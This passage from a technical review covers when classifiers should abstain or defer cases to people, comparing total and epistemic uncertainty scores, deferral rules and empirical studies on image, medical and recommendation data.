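| Epistemic | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.233 |

Total uncertainty did best whichever loss the scores were based on, and the version based on 0/1 loss did best overall, as the theory predicts. The choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice between total and epistemic uncertainty, since the epistemic score based on 0/1 loss was as good as the total score based on log loss. Results on a second dataset, of poker hands, followed the same pattern. When the researchers measured performance by log loss or squared error instead, total uncertainty still did best, but basing it on the same loss used to measure performance made no clear difference.

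A single network's highest class probability is already an estimate of total uncertainty under 0/1 loss, and it is hard to beat. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) compared ten uncertainty scores on classifying sentences in several languages as simple or complex. The highest class probability was among the best by nearly all their measures. Abstaining on the most uncertain 10% of sentences raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.81 to 0.85 on the dataset used for training.

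### Charging only for avoidable loss

Under Franc and Paplham's epistemic reject option, the classifier's loss is only its regret when it predicts and a fixed amount δ when it abstains.

In the proof, the best prediction is still the one with the lowest expected loss, because the Bayes risk doesn't depend on what the classifier predicts. The penalty for each input is then E(x), the expected regret, if the classifier predicts and δ if it abstains, so it should predict when E(x) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.1 and 0/1 loss, it would predict on the crowded input, where epistemic uncertainty is 0.04, and abstain on the isolated one, where it is 0.25.

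Adding the aleatoric uncertainty A(x) to both sides makes the comparison with Chow's rule easier. The condition becomes

$$T(x)\le A(x)+\delta,$$

which is Chow's rule with a higher price for abstaining on noisy inputs. This price is right if someone has to decide the case anyway and will suffer the same unavoidable loss. No doctor can tell which of two patients with identical records will fall ill again, so withholding a forecast because the outcome is random gains nothing. An investor who declines a risky bet, on the other hand, avoids the whole expected loss, and Chow's rule is the right one.

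Franc and Paplham compared the rules on simulated regression data. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew a random cubic curve and generated noisy points around it, with more noise at larger x. They then ranked new inputs by epistemic uncertainty, by total uncertainty, or by the noise estimate of a model fitted by maximum likelihood. They scored each ranking by the regret on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage.

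Epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training size. With little data, total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of it was epistemic. As the training set grew, noise came to make up most of total uncertainty, whose results approached those of the noise estimate alone. The simulation confirms the proof under ideal conditions, in which the Bayesian model knew the exact noise level at every input and its prior was the distribution that generated the curves. It doesn't show that a neural network's epistemic estimate would do as well.

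### Limits on both risk and regret

Many systems need both a low error rate and few avoidable errors. Paplhám and colleagues consider a classifier that should answer as many cases as possible while keeping its average risk on accepted inputs below r and its average regret there below γ. They prove that the best rule is to predict when

$$(1-w)\,A(x)+w\,E(x)\le\tau,$$

for some threshold τ and some weight w between 1/2 and 1. Here A and E are the true Bayes risk and regret at the input, not a model's estimates of them.

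Lagrange multipliers, which turn each limit into a price, show where the weights come from. If μ is the price of risk and ν the price of regret, the classifier should predict when μT + νE is below a threshold. Since T = A + E, this sum equals μA + (μ + ν)E. Dividing by 2μ + ν gives the formula above, with

$$w=\frac{\mu+\nu}{2\mu+\nu}.$$

If only the limit on risk matters, ν is zero and w is 1/2, which ranks inputs by total uncertainty, as in Chow's rule. If only the limit on regret matters, w is 1 and the rule is the epistemic reject option. Regret never gets less weight than noise, because it is part of the risk and counts towards both limits. Abstaining on aleatoric uncertainty alone is therefore not optimal for any such pair of limits. The theorem assumes that the scores vary continuously, so that ties don't matter.

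Suppose a noisy input has A = 0.40 and E = 0.02, while a sparse input has A = 0.05 and E = 0.30.

| w | Score of noisy input | Score of sparse input | Withhold first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.18 | Noisy |
| 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.24 | Sparse |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | Sparse |

The order reverses at w = 5/9, or about 0.56, where the penalty on regret is a quarter of the penalty on risk. A modest extra concern about avoidable errors can therefore change which input the classifier should abstain on. With fixed thresholds, the two rules can make opposite decisions. Chow's rule with λ = 0.38 abstains only on the noisy input, whose total is 0.42, while the epistemic rule with δ = 0.1 abstains only on the sparse one. Neither calculation includes the errors of a person who might take over the case.

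### Fourteen methods compared by regret

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods, including ensembles, dropout, SNGP, DDU and evidential networks. They again treated the annotator distribution as the truth. Their data came from CIFAR-10H, eight DCIC datasets, and APPA-REAL, a dataset of faces with several guesses of each person's age.

The researchers ranked the methods by how well each method's scores identified inputs with high regret, then ranked them again on three common tests of uncertainty estimates. The table shows the correlation between the regret ranking and each of the other three, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The column for two runs shows how stable the regret ranking is when the researchers repeat the training. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training images and the second is for unfamiliar images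 that don't.

| Dataset | Two runs | Selective prediction | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 |
| DCIC, median | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Treeversity#6 (part of DCIC) | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 |

The methods that do best on selective prediction, which measures the total loss on accepted inputs, usually also do best on regret. This agreement comes mainly from the data and the networks. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the typical network's risk. Ranking the images by true risk or by regret gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, so a score that ranks images well by one also ranks them well by the other.

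The exception is Treeversity#6, a set of tree images, where the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25 for networks trained on the full annotator distributions. Regret was only 23% of the risk for these networks, and most of the remaining loss came from disagreement between annotators. When the researchers trained the networks on one label per image, regret rose to 59% of the risk and the correlation rose to 0.98. The choice between total and epistemic uncertainty thus matters more for a network that has learned the label probabilities well, and often matters little for an ordinary network trained on single labels.

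Paplhám and colleagues also asked whether two estimates help a method meet limits on both risk and regret. They measured how far each method fell short of the best achievable combinations of coverage, risk and regret, on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is a random order. On most of the datasets this test can't reveal a benefit, because ranking the images by true risk or by true regret gives such similar orders that one score is nearly optimal for every combination.

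Risk and regret clearly differ on Treeversity#6 and Pig, another DCIC set, so a second estimate could help. But across methods, the best weighted sum of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates reduced the shortfall by a median of only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, compared with the better of a method's single estimates. This left large shortfalls of 0.40 and 0.28. Even these gains are optimistic, because the researchers chose the weights on the test images. The theorem shows that accurate separate estimates would be useful, but those from current methods add little.

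The benchmark provides limited evidence about data sparsity for two reasons. Regret includes every avoidable error, so a model that is too crude or poorly trained has high regret even where data are plentiful. The results also depend on the loss, since a prediction can have regret under log loss but none under 0/1 loss. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings of the methods under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

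### The best scores for unfamiliar inputs and new labels

Detecting unfamiliar inputs, usually called out-of-distribution detection, is the most common test of epistemic scores, but it rewards a different quantity. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)},$$

which compares how common an input is in the two groups. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the classifier. If 10% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones are blurred in a certain way, the ratio for those images is 10, whether the classifier gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

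In practice the unfamiliar group is unknown, so systems use approximations. Hofman and colleagues compared versions of epistemic uncertainty based on different losses, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. With an ensemble, the version based on log loss (mutual information) scored a random CIFAR-100 image higher than a random CIFAR-10 image 86% of the time. The version based on 0/1 loss, which misses cases where the networks differ only in confidence, did so 76% of the time.

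Active learning, which means choosing the examples to label next, needs another score. To minimize error after retraining, the best single example to label is the one whose label is expected to reduce error most over all future inputs. Suppose one input has a regret of 0.30 but only one case in a million resembles it, while another has a regret of 0.02 and 10% of cases resemble it. Removing all the regret from the first group would lower the average loss over all inputs by 0.0000003, while removing it from the second would lower that average by 0.002. If the aim is to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters, the best score is mutual information.

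Paplhám and colleagues tested whether knowing the true regret would help in choosing which images to label. On DCIC, labelling the images with the highest true regret did no better than choosing at random, and about 4% worse in the median when networks trained on single labels. On APPA-REAL, it did better than random choice. On both, choosing by standard scores, such as the entropy of the network's prediction, generally worked better than choosing by true regret.

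They also built a one-dimensional regression problem where they could calculate every ideal score exactly. It has a region where the true curve oscillates quickly, one with few training examples and one with a lot of noise. With the score for risk, the model abstains in the noisy region. With the score for unfamiliar inputs, it abstains in the sparse region, and with the score for regret, it abstains where the fitted curve is wrong. A sparse region does no harm if the model happens to extrapolate well, so sparsity and regret are different targets even when we know both exactly.

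### Why selective classifiers fall short

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier with one that makes the same predictions but accepts all the correct ones first. If a classifier is right on 80% of all inputs, this ideal ordering gives 100% accuracy up to a coverage of 0.8. At a coverage of 0.9, it gives 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

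They prove that the gap is at most the sum of several terms:

- Label noise among the accepted inputs, which no classifier using the same features can avoid.
- Model limits, meaning errors on accepted inputs that the best possible classifier would not make.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost because the confidence score accepts the wrong inputs.
- Sampling error, which comes from measuring accuracy on a limited test set.
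- Imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

Suppose half of all inputs have certain labels and the other half have labels that are positive 60% of the time. A classifier that always picks the likelier class is right on 80% of inputs. At a coverage of 0.8, it would reach 100% accuracy if inputs were ordered ideally, but that ordering requires knowing how each random label turns out. The best ordering based on the features accepts all the certain inputs and some of the noisy ones, which gives 85% accuracy. No uncertainty score can recover the remaining 15 points, because they are due to label noise.

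If the score instead accepted all the noisy inputs first, accuracy would be 75%. The gap and the noise term would each be 25 points, and the ranking term would add another 10. Because the terms overlap, their sum is an upper limit on the gap rather than an exact breakdown of it. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, for example when a larger network both makes fewer errors and ranks them better.

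Recalibration, a common attempt to close the gap, adjusts a trained classifier's confidence to match its actual accuracy. If the adjustment is monotone, so that inputs keep the same order by confidence, the classifier accepts the same inputs at every coverage and the gap doesn't change. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all class scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. With three or more classes, it can change the order slightly. For example, if one input has class probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and another has 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, a temperature of 2 lowers the highest probability to 0.50 for the first and 0.48 for the second, so the two inputs swap places.

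Such swaps made little difference in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three network architectures but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging several networks changes which inputs appear uncertain. This supports using better estimates of total uncertainty, which doesn't require separating noise from sparsity.

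Recalibration still helps when abstaining carries a fixed penalty λ, because Chow's rule compares the expected loss itself with λ. For example, a monotone adjustment based on clean labels would correct the low confidence that comes from training on randomly flipped labels.

### Defects in medical devices

*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman, 2026) applies abstention to two tasks. In the first, a network uses six measurements from a simulated production line, such as humidity and solder temperature, to classify a circuit as having no defect, an open circuit or a solder bridge. In the second, it reads medical device problem reports submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration and predicts whether the outcome was a malfunction, an injury, a serious injury or a death.

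| Task | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy when abstaining on up to about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated production line | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| Simulated line, classes overlap more | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Device reports | 94.7% | 97.2% |

On the device reports, the error rate fell by almost half. If the networks with and without abstention make roughly the same mistakes, about 28% of the withheld predictions were wrong. Withholding them would then be worthwhile on average if a person's review costs less than 28% as much as an error. Accuracy was almost perfect at about 70% coverage.

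Butt and colleagues describe the score behind these decisions as epistemic, but it doesn't isolate data sparsity. They give the network an extra output, the reserve, in addition to one output per class. Training rewards the network with

$$\log(k\,\hat p_y+\hat p_{\text{reserve}}),$$

where $\hat p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and k is a number between 1 and the number of classes. The network is like a gambler who can bet on the classes or keep part of the money. With two classes, if the likelier one has a true probability of p, the reserve that maximises the expected reward is

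$$\hat p_{\text{reserve}}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{k}{k-1}(1-p)\right).$$

The ideal reserve is proportional to the chance of error until the reserve reaches 1. An input whose label is as random as a coin toss gets the largest reserve no matter how many labelled neighbours it has, so the ideal reserve behaves like the score in Chow's rule. The experiments fit this reading, because in a three-class illustration the rejected inputs lay mainly along class boundaries.

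The results therefore support abstaining on total uncertainty, which is a reasonable aim for a factory that can inspect doubtful parts. They don't show that the extra output is necessary, because the main comparison is with a network that never abstains. Withholding the predictions with the lowest class probability might work as well. The report data also have weaknesses, since the labels for serious injuries come from a keyword search of the same reports that the network takes as input, and near-identical reports of one event may appear in both the training and test sets.

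### When answering fewer cases lowers accuracy

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always make the remaining answers more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies this for systems that rank options, such as film recommenders and hospital triage queues. Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the cases in every band just below a threshold are no more accurate on average than all the cases above it.

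Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of cases in its most confident third, 90% in the middle third and 50% in the least confident third. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If it abstains on the least confident third, its accuracy on the remaining cases rises to 80%, but if it also abstains on the middle third, its accuracy falls back to 70%.

Doku argues that whether the condition holds depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from having few observations, such as a film with hardly any ratings, and corresponds to data sparsity. Contextual uncertainty comes from factors the system doesn't observe, such as a viewer's mood, or from tastes that change over time. An unobserved mood counts as label noise in the sense used here, while changing tastes make the data in use differ from the training data.

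A test on 100,000 film ratings used the number of earlier ratings as the confidence score. The table shows the typical error in predicting ratings of one to five stars.

| Test cases and score | No abstention | Abstain on 10% | Abstain on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, rating counts | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| New films, rating counts | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| Later ratings, rating counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
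| Later ratings, five models' disagreement | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

For new users, the error fell steadily as the system withheld predictions about rarely rated films. For later ratings, it fell at first and then rose above its starting point, because a long history is little help in telling whether someone's taste has changed. Withholding predictions on which five models disagreed worked much better for these later ratings. Counting ratings helped only slightly even for new users, and the counts correlated very weakly with the accuracy of individual predictions in every test. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for the failure over time comes mainly from this one dataset.

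Doku also tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Accuracy rose from 35% when the system answered every case to 86% when it answered only the 8% with the highest confidence. Doku takes the steady rise as evidence that missing data caused most of the uncertainty, but a good estimate of total uncertainty would produce the same rise if noise were the cause. The confidence score combined the margin between the two most likely pathways with the share of relevant medical features on record, so it could respond to either cause.

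Before using a system, someone can easily check this condition by sorting held-out cases into bands of confidence and seeing whether accuracy rises from each band to the next. On one set of online shopping data, a hand-made score failed this check because its low-confidence cases had a higher success rate than its medium-confidence cases. A logistic regression on the same features put the bands in the right order.

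## When handing a case to a person helps

Abstaining carries the same penalty whichever case the classifier withholds, but the value of deferring depends on who takes over. A person may know something the classifier doesn't, or may lack the same facts and only add errors and delay. A system that defers therefore has to compare how well the classifier and the person would predict.

### The deferral rule

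Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer" in 2018, and much later work builds on a formulation that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. Let $T_m(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input x, $T_h(x)$ the person's expected loss there, and c the cost of asking. Handing the case over replaces the model's loss with the person's and adds c, so the system should defer when

$$T_m(x)>T_h(x)+c.$$

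Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the version for 0/1 loss with no penalty for deferring, in which the system defers if the person's chance of being right is higher than the true probability of the most likely class. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the version with a deferral penalty c for an already trained classifier. If reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, c reflects how scarce their time is, and the system should send them the cases with the largest difference between $T_m$ and $T_h$.

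If the person is never wrong, $T_h$ is zero and the rule becomes Chow's rule with an abstention cost of c. Some studies compare deferral methods under this assumption. Keller and colleagues object that these comparisons, like tests of abstention, reward a method for merely detecting ambiguity.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, apply similar reasoning to language models that carry out long tasks with tools. They argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether stepping in would change the outcome, not only on the probability of failure.

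### When the person sees the same features

Suppose the person sees exactly the features that the model sees. Neither can do better than the Bayes risk A(x), so each expected loss is the Bayes risk plus a regret:

$$T_m=A+E_m,\qquad T_h=A+E_h.$$

The Bayes risk appears on both sides of the rule and cancels. Deferral then pays only when

$$E_m>E_h+c,$$

that is, when the model's regret exceeds the person's regret plus the cost of asking. Label noise doesn't count in favour of deferral, however large it is.

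The noisy and sparse inputs from the discussion of abstention show the effect. The noisy input has a Bayes risk of 0.40 and a model regret of 0.02, while the sparse input has a Bayes risk of 0.05 and a model regret of 0.30. Suppose the person's regret is 0.05 on both inputs, and asking the person adds a penalty of 0.05.

| Case | Model's loss | Person's loss | Cost of asking | Gain from deferring |
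|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Sparse | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Noisy, person has information worth 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A system that defers the cases with the highest total uncertainty would send the noisy input to a reviewer first, which would add errors. Suppose 100 cases arrive, 90 like the noisy input and 10 like the sparse one, and a reviewer has time for 10. Sending 10 noisy cases adds 0.3 errors on average, whereas sending the 10 sparse ones prevents 2.5.

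A constant regret of 0.05 is a simplification, because noise can also make people less consistent. Nalisnick and colleagues model a person's answer as a random draw from that person's beliefs about the label. Someone who knows that 60% of such cases are positive, and answers "positive" 60% of the time, is wrong in 48% of cases, compared with 40% for someone who always answers "positive". If the less likely class has probability m, the regret from answering this way is m(1 − 2m), which is 0.08 for the noisy input and 0.045 for the sparse one. Deferring the noisy input to such a person would lose 0.11 instead of 0.08.

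### When the person knows more

A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know things that the patient's record leaves out. Let V(x) be the value of this information, meaning the amount by which it lowers the Bayes risk on average over cases with features x. The person's expected loss is then A − V + E_h, where the regret $E_h$ is now relative to the best prediction from everything the person knows. Deferral pays when

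$$E_m+V>E_h+c.$$

If the information is worth 0.20, deferring the noisy input produces a gain of 0.12 instead of a loss of 0.08, as in the last row of the table.

Information can't remove more risk than there is, so V is never larger than A. V is at most 0.40 at the noisy input and 0.05 at the sparse one. A high aleatoric score marks cases where a well-informed person could help a lot, but it doesn't show whether the available person is well informed. The common advice to send ambiguous cases to people makes much more sense for a doctor who can examine the patient than for a second reader of the same X-ray.

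The system also can't identify the cases the person knows more about. Suppose the doctor has information worth 0.30 on half of the noisy cases and none on the rest. Deferring gains 0.22 on the informed half and loses 0.08 on the other, so deferring all of them gains 0.07 per case. Deferring only the informed half would gain 0.11 per case, but the recorded features don't distinguish the two halves. Nalisnick and colleagues show that, in general, the part of the system that chooses who decides must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person is better and where the model is. This requirement grows with the person's expertise, and the system can't meet it when the person relies on information it doesn't observe. Letting people hand cases back is a partial remedy, since they know which cases they have extra information about.

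When the correct answer is defined as whatever a group of experts would decide, asking the whole group also removes label noise. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, give the example of a hospital that treats the majority vote of its five radiologists as the truth but can't afford to ask all five about every image. Suppose each would independently call an image positive with probability 0.6. A classifier that knows this can predict the majority vote correctly 68% of the time. Seeing one radiologist's vote raises that to only 70%, seeing three raises it to 83%, and seeing all five gives the answer with certainty. A single reviewer therefore adds little on an ambiguous image, and the full panel adds much more but costs five times as much.

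Experts' votes are correlated. If two radiologists almost always agree, there is almost no point in asking both. Kelly and colleagues estimate these correlations as votes arrive, predict the votes they haven't yet collected, and use the predictions to decide whom to ask next. They tested the method on human votes for two medical image tasks and two sets of everyday photographs, including CIFAR-10H. It needed fewer queries than the alternatives to predict the experts' consensus.

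### Routing on estimates of noise and sparsity

Researchers have tested several ways of choosing cases for deferral, but none of the five routing studies discussed here had people decide the deferred cases as they arose. Two used stored human labels, two used a stronger model in place of a person, and one removed the deferred cases.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* comes closest to routing cases by whether their uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Its model classifies restaurant reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The epistemic score is the disagreement between several small networks, and the aleatoric score comes from a separate output trained to predict annotator disagreement. Splitting each score at its median gives four groups, each with a recommended action.

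| Epistemic score | Aleatoric score | Recommended action | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Human review | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

The cases sent to human review are the ones the model classifies most accurately. If a reviewer were right 90% of the time in every group, reviewing this group would raise its accuracy by 4 points, compared with 11 points for the automated group and 33 for the group marked for data collection. Collecting data may improve a later version of the model, but the current version is wrong on more than 40% of the cases marked for data collection, so the deferral rule would send those cases to a person.

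The paper supports reviewing ambiguous cases because people may legitimately disagree about them, even where the model matches the recorded label. This is reasonable for an organisation that wants a person to answer for contested judgements. That aim is different from reducing errors, so accuracy can't measure whether the policy achieves it.

A second experiment in the same paper seems to support human help on ambiguous inputs. The model first estimates intermediate concepts, such as whether a review praises the food, and the experimenters replaced some of these estimates with the true values. Correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy by 18.7 points on the restaurant reviews and 19.1 on film reviews. Correcting those with the highest epistemic scores raised it by 6.4 and 2.1. This would fit a case where the person has extra information, because a true value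 can resolve what is unclear in an ambiguous text.

However, the reported figures don't fit together. The paper describes replacing the top five concepts, but the restaurant data have only four, so both strategies should have replaced all of them. On the film reviews, the paper's main models are already right about 90% of the time, so a gain of 19 points is possible only if this experiment started from a much weaker model. A reviewer who reads the same ambiguous sentence may also be unable to supply the true value.

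### Deferring the cases most likely to hide severe disease

Toure and Stephens studied deferral for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Missing a severe case does far more harm than a false alarm, which leads only to another examination. They combined three public collections into a set of 39,970 retinal photographs with four grades of disease, the two most severe of which require treatment. Their Bayesian network made 30 predictions for each photograph, with weights drawn from the posterior.

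Mutual information gives one epistemic score for the whole prediction, so it can't distinguish doubt between two mild grades from doubt about a severe one. Toure and Stephens split it approximately into a contribution from each class. If the probability of class k has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ over the 30 predictions, its contribution is

$$C_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

Dividing the variance by the mean gives more weight to rare classes. A standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.021 when the mean probability is 0.06, which is typical of the most severe grade, but 0.0025 when the mean is 0.5.

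They compared ten scores on 7,948 test photographs. The next table shows how often the network graded severe cases as mild, among those it kept. The first column of figures summarises this rate over all levels of coverage.

| Score used to defer | All coverage levels | Coverage of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Entropy (total uncertainty) | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
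| Summed variance of the severe grades | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Larger $C_k$ of the two severe grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |

The per-class score did best, and mutual information clearly beat entropy. The second result is not strong evidence against deferring on total uncertainty, because entropy is total uncertainty for log loss and the table counts only missed severe disease. For that loss, total uncertainty would be the predicted probability of a severe grade on photographs that the network is about to call mild. None of the ten scores measures this, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from isolating epistemic uncertainty and how much came from concentrating on the severe grades.

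The ranking also depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior. With dropout, the per-class score was hardly better than mutual information (0.419 against 0.425). A related score, which is high when the sampled predictions shift probability between a mild grade and a severe one, did far better at 0.197. That score did worse with the original network, at 0.416. A hospital would need to compare the scores on its own network before choosing one.

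Toure and Stephens removed the deferred photographs from the calculation, so the study measures how safe the remaining automatic decisions are. Even at 80% coverage, the best score left 30% of the retained severe cases graded as mild. Testing whether clinicians would do better on the deferred photographs would require clinicians to read them.

### Routing on comparative advantage

Another approach is to estimate directly where the person, or a stronger model, does better than the classifier. Soen and colleagues do this for a fixed classifier and a fixed expert:

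1. Take labelled examples that neither of them trained on.
2. Weight each example by exp(−loss/γ), once with the classifier's loss and once with the expert's. The constant γ controls how sharply a loss reduces the weight.
3. Train a scorer to tell the two weighted sets apart, which amounts to estimating the ratio between the classifier's weight and the expert's at each input.
4. Defer the inputs with the lowest ratios.

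With 0/1 loss and γ = 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.135. At the noisy input, the classifier's average weight is 0.64 and the person's is 0.61, a ratio of 1.04. At the sparse input, the weights are 0.70 and 0.91, a ratio of 0.76. The method therefore defers the sparse input first, without estimating noise or sparsity. Soen and colleagues describe the principle as deferring when labels are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

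The tests used small image networks as classifiers and mostly larger ones as experts. They flipped labels in some classes, made other classes rare, or made the expert a specialist by removing 80% of its training examples for the other classes. All the methods performed similarly on clean data, but on the altered data the density-ratio method was usually best or second best, and deferring on the classifier's confidence was consistently worse. Deferring on confidence did especially badly on skin images with a specialist expert, because the classifier's confidence contains no information about what the expert is good at.

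Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a system that learns as it runs and is told only whether the answer it chose was right. One of their tests used the human labels in CIFAR-10H. They split each image's labels into three groups and treated each group as an expert who answers with a random label from it. They then added errors so that each expert was reliable on only four of the ten classes, which lowered the experts' accuracy to about 44%. They also blurred the test images with random noise.

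The system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a simpler rule that kept a case when the classifier's confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise sent it to a random expert. Almost all of the advantage came from choosing the right expert. The experts were correct on 68% of the cases the system sent them and 40% of those assigned at random.

The system was much worse at deciding when to defer, since it handed over about 95% of all images. The simpler rule kept 45% of them, and its reported figures imply that the classifier was right on about 88% of those. Keeping the same 45% and sending the rest to well-chosen experts might have given an accuracy near 77%, if the experts did as well on that subset. The result supports matching cases to people's strengths, and suggests that confidence is still useful for deciding which cases need a person.

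Keller and colleagues tested referral in simulated household tasks, where a robot could hand a situation to a supervisor policy that had trained on more demonstrations. The supervisor succeeded in about 80% of attempts, while the robot's own policy succeeded in 24% at first and in about half after ten rounds of further training. Keller and colleagues scored each ranking of situations by how much success it added, on a scale where 0 is referral in random order and 1 is referral in order of the true gain from referral.

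Their sparsity scores reached 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as the 0.48 from disagreement between two separately trained policies. Scores based on the spread of a single policy's outputs, which mainly reflect noise, ranged from −0.13 to 0.29. This agrees with the derivation, because referring a case to the supervisor doesn't help with randomness that affects the robot and supervisor alike.

Counting the training demonstrations for each task did just as well as the uncertainty scores, at 0.52. The scores mostly reflected which tasks the robot had never practised. Among situations from the same task, the best uncertainty score reached only 0.11 after ten rounds. Chance was part of the reason, since 44% of the variation in outcomes at that stage was between repeated attempts from the same starting point. But ranking situations by the gain observed in a single attempt reached 0.27 on the other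 attempts, so there were predictable differences that the uncertainty scores didn't capture.

### Can a system learn to defer without the split?

Critics of the decomposition can point out that a deferral system never needs it. The system can score each training case 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise. The average score at an input equals $T_m-T_h$, and the Bayes risk cancels in the difference. The system can then use a regression that predicts this average to decide when to defer. The regression also accounts for the person's extra information as far as the recorded features allow, which no estimate of the model's uncertainty can do.

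This is right in principle, but the data it requires are hard to collect. Each training case needs a reliable label and the person's answer, and the cases where deferral is most valuable are rare by definition. Suppose that at inputs like the sparse one, only the person is right in 30% of cases, only the model is right in 5%, and both are right or both wrong in the rest. The person's average advantage is then 0.25. Showing that this exceeds the 0.05 penalty for deferring, by a margin of two standard errors, takes about 29 such cases. If one case in 10,000 is of this kind, ordinary data collection would need about 290,000 cases with answers from both the person and the model to include 29 of them.

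A sparsity score can flag such inputs without any human answers. Keller and colleagues fitted theirs without the supervisor's outcomes, and it still captured half of the possible gain over random referral. Regression on the direct comparison can also be erratic. In Soen and colleagues' tests, it was among the strongest competitors and beat their own method in two settings, but it failed badly on tissue images with a specialist expert. They suggest overfitting as the cause.

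A learned comparison also depends on the people whose answers trained it. Dang and colleagues note that standard methods assume a fixed group of experts and use every expert's answer to every training case, but clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate when tired. An estimate of the model's regret stays valid when the reviewer changes, so only the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy needs updating.

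Sparsity scores have the opposite weakness, because they include no information about the person. The robot's supervisor had trained on all the tasks, so the supervisor was almost certain to do better on those unfamiliar to the robot. But a doctor, like the classifier, may never have seen a particular rare disease. The most defensible design uses the learned comparison where there are enough human answers, and elsewhere combines a sparsity score with a cautious guess about how well people handle unfamiliar cases. None of the five studies tests this combination.

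### What people do when the system abstains

The derivation treats the person's regret as fixed, but that regret can depend on what the system shows them. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, and analysed responses from the 108 who passed the attention checks. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as one about wanting good quality whatever the brand. Each phrase came from someone describing one of the two products, so the correct answers were known.

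The researchers scripted suggestions that participants believed came from a company's software. The suggestions for clear phrases were always correct. For ambiguous phrases, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw wrong ones, and a third saw none.

| Software's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on them | Rated competence (1 to 7) | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
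| Correct suggestion | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No suggestion | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 27 points, while correct ones raised it by 7 points, which was not significant. If these effects combine in proportion to how often each kind of suggestion occurs, suggestions on ambiguous phrases raise accuracy only when at least 79% of them are right. Few classifiers are that accurate on ambiguous cases. If 60% of suggestions were right, participants would be right about 62% of the time, which is worse than with no suggestions.

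Many participants didn't notice the influence. Of those who saw wrong suggestions, 56% said that the software had not affected their decisions. This is a reason to hide the model's guess when passing on an ambiguous case, because a reviewer who sees it may repeat the error that deferral is meant to prevent.

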